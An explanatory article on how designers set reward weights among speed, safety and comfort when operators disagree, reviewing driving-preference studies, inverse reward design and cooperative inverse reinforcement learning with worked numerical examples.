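# Learning reward trade-offs from people who disagree when designing safe autonomous systems

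## What is a reward trade-off, and why do operators' differences matter to a designer?

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, a household robot or the aircraft unit that warns pilots away from a collision, chooses its own actions or advice without a person directing each step. Engineers commonly steer such a system with a reward function, a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and the system picks the behaviour that scores highest. Passengers in a self-driving car want to arrive soon, stay clear of other traffic and have a smooth ride, but a car that leaves a longer gap arrives later. A reward trade-off is the rate at which the reward function exchanges one goal for another.

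Somebody has to set that rate. A designer would naturally ask the system's operators, meaning the people who use it, ride in it, supervise it or set requirements for it, but they do not all give the same answer.

### Features, weights and policies

A feature is one measured aspect of behaviour, such as speed, safety margin or comfort. Weights are numbers that fix how much each feature counts. With φ for the list of feature values and w for the list of weights, the usual reward is a weighted sum:

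R = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃

*Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) presents a way to learn a task by watching an expert, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. It gives driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to trade off different goals. Most driving research uses weighted sums, although they cannot represent some people's preferences. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) takes the weights to be positive and to sum to 1, so only their proportions matter.

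A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Changing the weights changes which policy scores highest, sometimes abruptly. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes a simulated car that has to merge into the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, where another vehicle is already driving. When one parameter of the reward is set low, the car slows down and merges behind the other vehicle; when it is set high, the car speeds up and merges in front. The driving system in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has separate reward components for aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, alongside a fixed core of basic driving skill. Each component produces a recognisably different driving style when it is given all the adjustable weight.

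### Three policies and three operators

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the designer's problem. A car can drive in a Brisk, Balanced or Cautious style, and each style has a value from 0 to 1 (higher is better) for speed, safety margin and comfort. Three operators weight those features, in that order, as follows: A (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), B (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An operator's score for a style is the weighted sum of its values, so A's score for Brisk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.77. The other eight scores are calculated the same way.

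| Policy | Speed | Safety margin | Comfort | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | **0.77** | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.47 | **0.76** | **0.73** |

A wants Brisk. B and C both want Cautious, B mostly for the safety margin and C mostly for the comfort. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature a person would give up to gain a given amount of the other. To gain 0.1 of speed, A would give up as much as 0.35 of safety margin, while B would give up only about 0.03.

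As Hayes and colleagues define it, one policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. A fourth policy at (0.5, 0.6, 0.6) would be worse than Balanced on all three features, so the designer could reject it without consulting anyone. Brisk, Balanced and Cautious are all on the front, so the designer needs weights as well as engineering skill to choose among them.

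No set of weights the designer picks will match every operator's ranking. Because the weights sum to 1, Brisk's score minus Cautious's score simplifies to the speed weight minus 0.4. A designer who sets the speed weight above 0.4 therefore ranks Brisk over Cautious, as A does, and one who sets it lower ranks Cautious over Brisk, as B and C do. At exactly 0.4 the two policies tie, which matches no operator's view. Intermediate weights such as (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) put Balanced first, which is no operator's first choice. On each operator's own scale, Balanced scores 0.14 lower than Brisk for A, and 0.08 and 0.05 lower than Cautious for B and C respectively.

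Declining to choose weights doesn't help either. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving papers they reviewed add the reward terms together, which amounts to equal weights. In the example, equal weights leave Balanced and Cautious tied at 0.67, with Brisk behind at 0.60, so the plain sum goes against A's preference. A private car might offer each owner a setting, but a taxi that A and B share has to use one setting for both.

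### Who counts as an operator

The most obvious operators are the passenger and the driver who supervises a partly automated car. Operators also include a taxi company that owns a fleet, a regulator who sets requirements for it, and, in an aircraft, the pilot who must act on a warning. These people can prefer different trade-offs because of their roles as well as their tastes, since a fleet owner pays for the fuel and repairs while a passenger feels the braking.

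In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) consider a wider group with a stake in how a car drives: passengers, manufacturers, partner businesses, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. They add that the right balance among these interests could vary by region, even for the same car, because values and driving culture vary.

The pedestrians and residents on that list are bystanders, people the car's behaviour affects but whom usually nobody consults. If the designer adopts A's weights, a cyclist beside the car gets Brisk's smaller safety margin, even though the table has no column for the cyclist. So even a design that satisfied A, B and C perfectly could be unfair to people outside the car.

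### Error, ignorance and real differences

"We don't know the weights" can describe different situations. Suppose a designer shows many people clips of Brisk and Cautious and asks which they prefer, and half choose each one.

One explanation is error. Each person may have settled weights but answer unreliably, because the clips went by too fast or the two rides seemed about equally good. The same person may give a different answer tomorrow.

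Another possibility is that the person's answers are good but the designer hasn't asked enough questions. If C has answered one question, picking Cautious over Brisk, the designer has learned only that C's speed weight is below 0.4. B's weights would also fit that answer. A question that set safety margin against comfort could distinguish C's weights from B's.

Heterogeneity means that A and B have different weights, even when both answer carefully and the designer knows their weights exactly. How much real people's weights differ has to be measured. But where they do differ, better data only makes the disagreement clearer, and the designer still has to decide whose preferences the car will follow.

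The 50/50 split by itself cannot tell the designer which of these is going on. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for anonymous either-or answers, and they also show what extra data would help. Let D_diff be the chance that two different people disagree on a question, and D_same the chance that one person, asked twice, gives two different answers. Then

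D_diff − D_same = τ/2

where τ measures lasting disagreement: it is the variance, from person to person, of their average answer, counting one option as +1 and the other as −1. If everyone is flipping a mental coin, both chances are one half and τ is 0. If half the people always pick Brisk and half always pick Cautious, two strangers still disagree half the time but nobody ever contradicts themselves, so τ is 1.

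Repeating a question doesn't distinguish people who have no preference, but whom the form forces to choose, from people who answer at random. A "no preference" button separates the two groups. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated answers. The formula also assumes that a person's second answer does not depend on the first, so someone who remembers yesterday's answer and repeats it for consistency will look more settled than they are.

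Designers can express their uncertainty about the weights as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each set of weights that might be right. Decision theory traditionally treated a person's utilities as known. Chajewska (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, argued for treating them like any other unknown quantity, and estimated their distribution from a database of people's partly recorded preferences about prenatal diagnosis. The model allowed for distinct subgroups in the population. Using this distribution meant that a new person had to answer far fewer questions.

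However, the same distribution can mean two different things. Say the designer gives A's, B's and C's weights a probability of one third each. If this describes a single passenger of unknown type, one reliable answer of "Cautious over Brisk" rules out A's weights and leaves B's and C's at one half each. These updated probabilities are called the posterior, and more answers will narrow it further. If the distribution instead describes everyone who rides in the fleet, a third of the riders want Brisk, and asking more questions won't change that.

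Designers can easily mistake real differences between people for error. According to *Judging with Confidence* (2025), the standard way of training language models on human preferences treats different people's answers as noisy readings of one true preference, when the differences often reflect what those people value. A designer of a driving system who averages everyone's answers into one set of weights makes the same assumption.

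### Why weights are hard to tune by hand

In practice most designers guess the weights, look at how the system behaves and adjust them, rather than inferring them from anyone. Knox and colleagues asked researchers who had published driving systems how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had written a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or the features by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and seeing what reward they bring. They found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

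The main difficulty is that one set of weights has to work in every condition. For example, a single rider might want Brisk on a dry road and Cautious on a wet one, and rain might cut Brisk's safety margin from 0.5 to 0.2 and change nothing else. If the safety weight is fixed at 0.2 and these are the only two policies, the speed weight must be above 0.40 for the dry road and below 0.46 for the wet one. A designer who tuned the car in good weather could easily have settled on 0.6, and the car would then choose Brisk in the rain. Each added condition, such as snow, roadworks or a school crossing, can narrow the range of weights that satisfies all of them but cannot widen it.

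He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe this cycle for a car that has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law. The engineer finds weights that work in some representative scenes and revises them each time they fail in another scene, possibly until well after the car is on the road. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, note that changing the weights to fix one environment often makes them fail in another. They had 30 people choose weights for a navigation puzzle and 60 for a simulated robot arm working near a person and a vase. Each participant chose one set of weights for all the environments together and also chose separate weights for each environment, which software then combined. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average. It also cut regret, the reward lost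 by following the wrong weights, by 69.8% in environments the participants had not seen.

Experts have this problem too. Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts a toy task in which a simulated creature on a small grid has to keep itself fed, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Of these experts, 53% wrote rewards that failed to describe the task. They tended to score each moment by how good it looked, while the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time. If being hungry but not thirsty earns as much as being fed, the highest-scoring plan is to stay at the water and drink.

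Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to match one expert's preferences by tuning eight weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. Those who worked unaided changed the weights about 50 times on average, and their landers touched down on the pad in 20% of trials. Those who saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices made 44 changes and reached 63%. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

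All of these experiments gave participants a target: a path to reproduce, a task to complete or one expert's choices to match. Participants did not have to work out what the riders wanted or whose wishes came first, so the experiments measured only the difficulty that exists even when everyone agrees. A designer facing A, B and C also has to deal with their disagreement.

Reward weights don't always need precise tuning. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), a study of simulated arm movements, found a fairly wide range of workable weights. With no penalty for effort, the weight on distance could vary a thousandfold with little effect. When effort was penalized, too large an effort weight made the simulated arm fail its task. Similarly, in the driving example, every speed weight from 0 up to 0.4 ranks Cautious above Brisk. Precision matters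 near the point where the ranking flips, but if two operators' weights fall on opposite sides of that point, no single weight will suit them both.

Hand-tuning the weights also leaves the choice of trade-off to the engineer, though the people who have to use the system ought to be making it. Hayes and colleagues call hand-tuning a "semi-blind manual process". The engineer tries a handful of weightings and stops at the first acceptable result, so neither the engineer nor the users see the alternatives. The weights also don't translate simply into outcomes, so doubling the weight on a power station's output does not necessarily double the output.

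Language models can now do much of the tuning. They write the reward as computer code, see how the trained system performs and revise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that their rewards typically score far above human-written ones. The tuning still depends on someone's judgement of good behaviour. When two of the study's authors rated videos of the trained robots, their ratings of whether a robot had done its task correlated at 0.83, but their ratings of whether it had done the task in the way they expected correlated at 0.54. The lower correlation could mean that the two raters wanted different things or that each was unsure, the same ambiguity as in the 50/50 split.

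## How much do people differ over speed, safety and comfort?

The weights for A, B and C are invented. Differences among real people are harder to determine, partly because most studies of passengers don't measure weights. Researchers usually put people in a simulated car that drives in several styles and ask them to rate each ride. The styles range from defensive, with long gaps and slow turns, to aggressive, with short gaps and fast turns.

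This scale mixes the three features. A defensive car is slower, but it leaves more room and brakes more gently. Someone who prefers it could be like B, who wants the safety margin, or like C, who wants the comfort. Ratings of styles can therefore show how much people differ over Brisk and Cautious, but usually not why.

### How people drive and how they want a car to drive

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether watching people drive reveals what they want as passengers. They had 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, drive a simulated 9.6-mile route with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. On a later day, the students rode as passengers while the car repeated some of the driving tasks in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and the student's own.

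The students did not know that one of the styles was theirs. The researchers had changed the scenery and smoothed the steering, because people in a pilot study had recognised their own driving from its quirks. After each task the students rated every style on a seven-point scale for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tasks, usually a more defensive one. Basu and colleagues scored each style's defensiveness by averaging measures such as following distance and turning speed. The score of the style a student preferred correlated at 0.86 with the score of the style they believed was their own. The score of that believed style correlated at only 0.40 with the score of their actual driving. Squaring these correlations shows that one score accounts for about 74% of the variation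 in the other in the first case and 16% in the second.

Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of the students failed to pick out their own driving. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than they would have.

This is a problem for learning from demonstrations, in which software watches a person drive and infers the weights that would explain the driving. Suppose A drives briskly but wants a calmer ride as a passenger. The software could accurately recover the weights A drives by, and A would still dislike the car's ride. More recordings wouldn't help, because they would only show more brisk driving. Asking A "Should the car drive like you?" could also mislead the designer, since A might say yes while picturing a calmer driver. The designer needs to know how A reacts as a passenger.

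With 15 students, the correlations are rough. The students also chose among only four styles, so the one they "preferred" was the best of those four, not necessarily the one they wanted. The simulator didn't move, which may have widened the gap between driving and riding. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, note that people tend to drive too fast in simulators without motion because they can't feel the car accelerate. If so, Basu's students may have driven more aggressively in the simulator than they do on the road.

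But Haselberger and colleagues got a similar result in a simulator that does move. They secretly recorded how 32 German drivers steered along a country road, then drove them along it in four styles, including a replay of their own steering. On average, the drivers rated the replay 7.06 out of 10 for comfort and a more passive style 8.40.

A larger survey also found that most people want a self-driving car to drive as they do, but less aggressively. For Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), Jamie Craig and Mehrdad Nojoumian asked 352 people about their own speed, lane changes, following distance and overtaking, and about how a self-driving car should do the same things. Men reported driving more aggressively than women did, and wanted slightly more aggressive cars.

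The survey conflicts with Basu's experiment on one point. The students in the experiment liked the driving style they believed was their own, whereas most survey respondents wanted a car that drove more calmly than they said they did. Trust may explain the difference. Respondents who at least somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving, and people who distrust a car have reason to want it to drive carefully.

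In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues looked at personality. In a moving simulator, 24 British drivers experienced recordings of a defensive and an aggressive human driver, and a machine-learned controller trained on ten people's driving. The participants rated each from −5 to +5 for comfort and for naturalness, defined as closeness to their own driving. The machine-learned controller was rated the least natural, though it had so little training data that it may not represent machine-learned driving in general. The defensive recording was rated the most comfortable, with odds of a high comfort rating 4 times those for the aggressive recording and 7 times those for the machine-learned controller.

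The drivers also filled in a questionnaire on sensation seeking, or appetite for risk. The 11 high scorers found the aggressive recording about as natural, in the sense of similar to their own driving, as the defensive one. They still found the defensive one more comfortable, by about the same margin as the 13 low scorers did. The groups are small, and Peng and colleagues analysed them separately, so it is uncertain how much they differ over naturalness.

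### How widely people's ratings spread

A designer can't tell from an average preference for calm driving how many people disagree with it. Haselberger and colleagues also report the standard deviation of the ratings, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. They based the passive and sporty styles on the calmer and sportier ends of real drivers' behaviour.

| Style | Average comfort (out of 10) | Standard deviation |
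|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.40 | 1.41 |
| Centre of the lane | 7.92 | 1.62 |
| Participant's own steering | 7.06 | 2.46 |
| Sporty | 5.80 | 2.40 |

Participants mostly agreed that the passive ride was comfortable, but disagreed much more about the sporty one. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, because ratings near the top have less room to spread. The ride based on the participant's own steering also differed from person to person. But Peng and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with fairly consistent ratings for the defensive recording and two clusters of naturalness ratings for the aggressive one.

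If a designer has to choose one style for everybody, a calm car would be a reasonable default for comfort, since few people rated it badly. A sporty car would please some passengers but make others quite uncomfortable.

Some people do want a faster car. In *Identification of Adaptive Driving Style Preference Through Implicit Inputs*, Zheng, Akash and colleagues (2022) put 36 people with an average age of 23 in a simulated partly automated car, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. The simulation paused between events so that participants could say whether they wanted the car to drive more aggressively, more defensively or the same. The researchers analysed 932 answers from 28 of the participants, of which 71% were for no change, 22% for more defensive driving and 8% for more aggressive driving.

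These percentages probably understate the disagreement. In four of the six sessions, the car was adjusting its style to each participant's answers, so people who answered "the same" could have been asking for different styles. The percentages are also of answers, not people, so the 70 requests for more aggressive driving could have come from a few people who asked often or from many who asked occasionally.

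### How often people agree about the same clip

Ratings are also hard to compare across people, because one person's 7 may be another person's 9. Choosing between two options avoids this problem. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) built a public dataset of such choices in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, with several ways of driving through each, and recruited 65 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These annotators had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and to pass a test on easy examples. They watched two videos of a car handling the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs of videos, or about 24 per pair.

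Helou and colleagues combined the annotators' choices using a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in their scores. They counted the video with the higher score as the crowd's choice. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time.

However, agreement varied a lot between pairs of videos. Helou and colleagues measured it as the difference between the two videos' vote counts, divided by the total number of votes. The table shows this as the share of votes for the more popular video.

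| Votes for the more popular video | Number of pairs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

Annotators came close to consensus on nearly half the pairs of videos and split almost evenly on about one in nine. In one pair, all 14 annotators rejected a video in which the car changed lanes to give more room to a pedestrian who wasn't on the road, so people don't always favour extra caution. In another, 29 of 34 preferred the car to hit a vehicle rather than a pedestrian. The other five may not have realised what they were choosing, because the videos didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

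The 84% figure measures how often one person agrees with the majority. Two people picked at random would agree less often, about three-quarters of the time if we take the midpoint of each band in the table. D_diff in Saravanan and colleagues' formula, the rate at which two people disagree, is therefore about a quarter. Helou and colleagues don't report D_same, the rate at which annotators contradicted themselves, so we can't tell how much of that quarter reflects lasting differences between people.

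Some of the near-even splits may not be disagreements. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes a similar dataset in which many pairs had no clear winner, such as a car that creeps forward and a car that stays put when both are safe. It excludes those pairs because a forced choice between two acceptable options adds noise. But *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* cites earlier studies in which people adjusted a car's driving style themselves and settled on stable preferences, provided the controls were easy to use. This suggests that at least some of the differences last.

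The Reasonable Crowd is more informative about safety and courtesy than about speed and comfort, which Helou and colleagues say are hard to judge from a simulation. The annotators chose the more "reasonable" driving, and someone could call a cautious car reasonable without wanting to ride in it. The scenarios had sunny weather and no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles.

### Differences between situations

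The same person can want different driving styles in different situations. In Basu's experiment, the difference between how students drove and how they wanted the car to drive changed significantly with the task. They wanted a car more defensive than their own driving when a slow vehicle forced them to change lanes with another car approaching fast, and when turning left at a light. But on a simpler lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car, and on average the students chose a style more aggressive than their own.

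Ratings of driving styles also vary with the weather and the type of road. Haselberger and colleagues' participants rated how relaxing the sporty style was at 6.11 out of 10 in clear weather and 5.09 in rain. In Peng's study, the odds of a high comfort rating for the defensive recording were 2.6 times those for the aggressive one on straight rural roads, and 19 times on the sharpest bends in villages.

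The effect of driving style on comfort can also depend on the situation. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated their comfort continuously during calm and dynamic rides, with and without a pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort in the calm ride, but the dynamic ride with a pedestrian caused the most severe discomfort. A designer who tested the dynamic style only on an empty road would underestimate how uncomfortable it can make passengers. People varied widely in when and how strongly they reacted.

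In *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues (2022) found that trust played an important part in what drivers of partly automated cars wanted. Preferences also varied with the traffic scenario, the car's current driving style and whether the driver had pressed the brake. Trust can change over a journey, so a driver who asks for caution at first may not want it later.

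Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, found more evidence of this dependence when they tested rulebooks, which are sets of driving rules with an order of priority, on the Reasonable Crowd data. One fixed order matched the crowd's choice for about 81% of pairs, and orders fitted separately to each scenario matched about 86%. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The fixed order ranked swerving to give them room above holding course, but most annotators preferred holding course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The five-point gain probably overstates the effect of context, because orders fitted to each scenario can also fit noise in the data.

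A person can need a different style in the rain without their weights changing, like the rider in the earlier wet-road example who switched from Brisk to Cautious. One set of weights can cover both wet and dry roads if the designer's features capture what rain does to the safety margin. Otherwise, the same rider will look inconsistent.

In Haselberger's figures, rain lowered the average relaxation rating for the sporty style by about 1 point. The standard deviation between people was about 2.3 points with or without rain. This rough comparison suggests that people differ from one another by more than rain changes the average rating, although some of the 2.3 points comes from careless answers and from people using the scale differently.

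The newest large dataset of driving styles, *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), doesn't allow this comparison. It labels nearly 30,000 clips of real driving in the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. The labels combine rules about speed, acceleration and gaps with the judgements of an AI model that interprets video, and people checked the borderline cases. Aggressive clips made up 11% of lane following, 32% of lane changes, 37% of driving on the internal roads of places such as hotels, hospitals and airports, and none of the driving in car parks.

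Hao and colleagues labelled clips rather than drivers, so the labels don't show whether a few of the more than 16 drivers were aggressive everywhere or most were aggressive when changing lanes. The totals also depend on the labelling method, which counted a clip as aggressive if either the rules or the AI model flagged it, but as conservative only if both did. The rules used different thresholds for different kinds of road.

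StyleDrive also shows only how people drove. Hao and colleagues use the labels to score self-driving software, and they let a car labelled "aggressive" accelerate 20% harder before it loses marks for comfort. This assumes that aggressive drivers are also tolerant passengers, but Peng's sensation seekers were not tolerant passengers.

### Who took part, and what they had at stake

Most of this evidence comes from small groups of fairly young people in simulators. Haselberger and colleagues list 20 earlier studies with 12 to 72 participants each, only two of which took place in ordinary traffic on real highways. Samples this small can reveal a general preference for calm driving, but they can't show what share of the public wants something else.

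Preferences may depend on age. Peng and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Hartwich and colleagues in which drivers aged 25 to 35 tended to prefer replays of their own driving, while drivers aged 65 to 84 preferred the younger group's faster style to their own. A study of students would miss this difference, which conflicts with the idea that everyone prefers a calmer version of their own driving.

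Simulator studies also lose some of the people whose views on comfort matter most. Ten of Haselberger's 42 recruits left early with motion sickness, so the results cover only the other 32. Those who left might have had much stronger feelings about cornering and braking. If so, the real spread is wider than the table shows.

The participants also didn't have to arrive anywhere on time, which made a slow, gentle ride easy to prefer, so the studies may well understate how much people care about speed. Haselberger and colleagues gave all their automated styles the same target speed to isolate the effect of steering. To learn how much speed someone would give up for comfort, a researcher would have to make the comfortable ride take longer and ask at what point the passenger would prefer the faster one.

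## Why treat the reward as uncertain, and what changes when a system does?

A designer who cannot find one set of weights to suit A, B and C could keep a separate set for each, give each set a probability and let the car choose a driving style on that basis. But if the car simply picks the style with the best average score, it will drive exactly as it would with one fixed set of weights. The uncertainty helps only if the car can use it for something other than averaging.

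### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that a designer's written reward function is evidence about what the designer wants, not a definition of it. Designers usually check a reward by watching how the system behaves in the situations they thought to test. A reward that passes is a good guide to what they want in those situations, but may be a poor one in others.

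In the earlier wet-road example, a designer who tested only on dry roads and set the speed weight to 0.6 would have seen the same ride with 0.42 or 0.7. But in the rain, 0.42 produces Cautious, while 0.6 still produces Brisk. So we can infer from the designer's 0.6 how the car should drive on dry roads, but not on wet ones.

Inverse reward design turns this idea into a formula. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w* the weights that describe what the designer really wants, and φ̃ the average feature values of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test situations. Then

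P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Under this formula, designers tend to write weights that lead to behaviour they would approve of in the situations they tested, and β sets how reliably they do so. Bayes' rule turns the formula into a posterior over w*. Weights that would have produced the same behaviour in the tests are about equally probable, whichever of them the designer wrote.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that took the written reward literally had no incentive to avoid the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst weights the posterior allowed reliably avoided the lava when it had a separate sensor for each terrain.

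In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements and no lava sensor. The method still worked well if the designer had written the reward directly on those measurements, but did much worse if the reward used the output of a classifier trained on dirt, grass and target. In the second case, the method had to both find a reward on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels and work out how uncertain that reward was.

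The designer in these tests was also simulated and had one true reward. Inverse reward design therefore gives a designer reason to be unsure of the weights even when there is only one operator. It does not cover the case where A, B and C each intend a different reward.

### A reward that only the person knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. Learning the reward helps the robot score well, so it has a reason to watch and ask questions without being separately programmed to do so. For the same reason, the person gains by teaching the robot.

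In their example, a person makes paperclips and staples with a robot's help. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the person, and one of each item is worth 1.00. If the person makes two staples, a robot that expects people to make whatever they value most will infer only that θ is below 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 in the demonstration but gains them 4.1 afterwards.

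A person who understands how the robot learns may choose to demonstrate something other than their favourite behaviour. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, robots lost less reward when they learned from demonstrations designed to teach than when they learned from demonstrations of the best behaviour.

Later work has made the game more practical. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cuts the computation by an exponential factor and no longer requires the person to be perfectly rational. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for many types of people, who differ in their tastes and in how reliably they choose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes one person who knows the objective. That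 assumption fails in a taxi that A and B share, because A knows only A's weights and B knows only B's. The 2016 paper leaves groups with competing objectives to future work.

### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Suppose the designer gives the sets of weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the car will learn nothing more. A policy with feature values φ has the expected reward

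p₁(w₁·φ) + p₂(w₂·φ) + p₃(w₃·φ) = (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃)·φ

The bracket on the right is the average of the three sets of weights. The policy with the highest expected reward is therefore the one a car would choose if it treated the average weights as certain. The same holds for rewards that are not weighted sums, because a policy's average score across several reward functions equals its score under the average of those functions.

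Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that has finished learning, extending a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir. In the paperclip game, a robot that believes θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/3 acts as though it were certain that θ is 1/6.

If the car's passenger is equally likely to be A, B or C, the average weights are about (0.37, 0.37, 0.27). Brisk then scores 0.620 on average, Balanced 0.663 and Cautious 0.653, so the car drives Balanced. It would make the same choice if all three operators agreed on those average weights. Only the average affects what the car does, so any information the designer has gathered about how much people differ goes unused.

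*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that maximising expected reward is not enough when the reward has a large variance, and recommends cautious behaviour and human review. Large variance alone does not change which policy has the highest expected reward, but it matters if the system can respond to it. Broadly, a system can respond by learning more about the reward, adapting to the person it is serving, or guarding against bad cases.

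### Learning about a passenger and adapting to each one

If the car finds out who its passenger is, it can drive Brisk for A and Cautious for B and C. The average score is then (0.77 + 0.76 + 0.73)/3 = 0.753, compared with 0.663 for Balanced. Questioning the passenger can therefore raise the average score by at most 0.09, and a passenger might find even one question more trouble than that gain is worth.

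One question is enough here, because an honest answer to "Brisk or Cautious?" separates A from the other two. A second question could separate B from C, but the answer wouldn't change what the system does, because both call for the same style. A system should ask about differences that would change its behaviour, which may not be the weights it is least certain about.

The gain from identifying the passenger also depends on the prior probabilities. If the chances of A, B and C are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, Cautious scores 0.722 on average without any questions, and identifying the passenger raises the average only to 0.752.

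*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this kind of learning to robots whose teaching data leave some features underspecified. The robot detects those features from statistical patterns in the data, then directs the person's attention to them when it asks for preferences. *UBP2* (2026) instead plans optimistically where the learned reward is uncertain. That makes sense while a system is practising, because it can learn about an option by trying it. In a taxi, it could mean giving a nervous passenger a Brisk ride to find out how they react.

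The same gain is available when the designer already knows everything about the riders as a group. In a fleet that serves A, B and C equally often, a button for each style would raise the average from 0.663 to 0.753.

But adaptation needs a separate ride for each person. When A and B share a taxi, the best single style is Brisk, which averages 0.665 between them. If each could have their own style, the average would be 0.765. The car knows both passengers' weights, so no question can recover the missing 0.10. It is the cost of their disagreement. (These averages also assume that A's points and B's are worth the same, which is an interpersonal comparison the designer has to justify.)

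GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, change the training objective so that a system learns a range of behaviour. They observe that standard training on a distribution of rewards often collapses to average behaviour, as the result above would suggest. Under their objective, the system draws several actions at a time and, for each possible reward, is scored only on the best of them. They prove that if several rewards are equally likely and each favours a different single action, the best policy under two or more draws chooses equally among those actions.

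The method was developed mainly for language models, where a user can pick from several answers. A car could similarly offer Brisk and Cautious, which would be enough to give A, B and C their favourites. But the gain depends on a person choosing between them. A car that picked by coin toss would average 0.637, worse than always driving Balanced.

### Planning for the worst case

If the car can neither ask nor adapt, it can still avoid styles that would be very bad for somebody. The table compares four ways of scoring the styles. Regret is the gap between a style's score for an operator and the score of that operator's favourite style. Bold marks the highest average, the highest worst score and the smallest regret.

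| Policy | Average, equal chances | Average, chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.620 | 0.572 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | **0.663** | 0.675 | **0.63** | **0.14** |
| Cautious | 0.653 | **0.722** | 0.47 | 0.30 |

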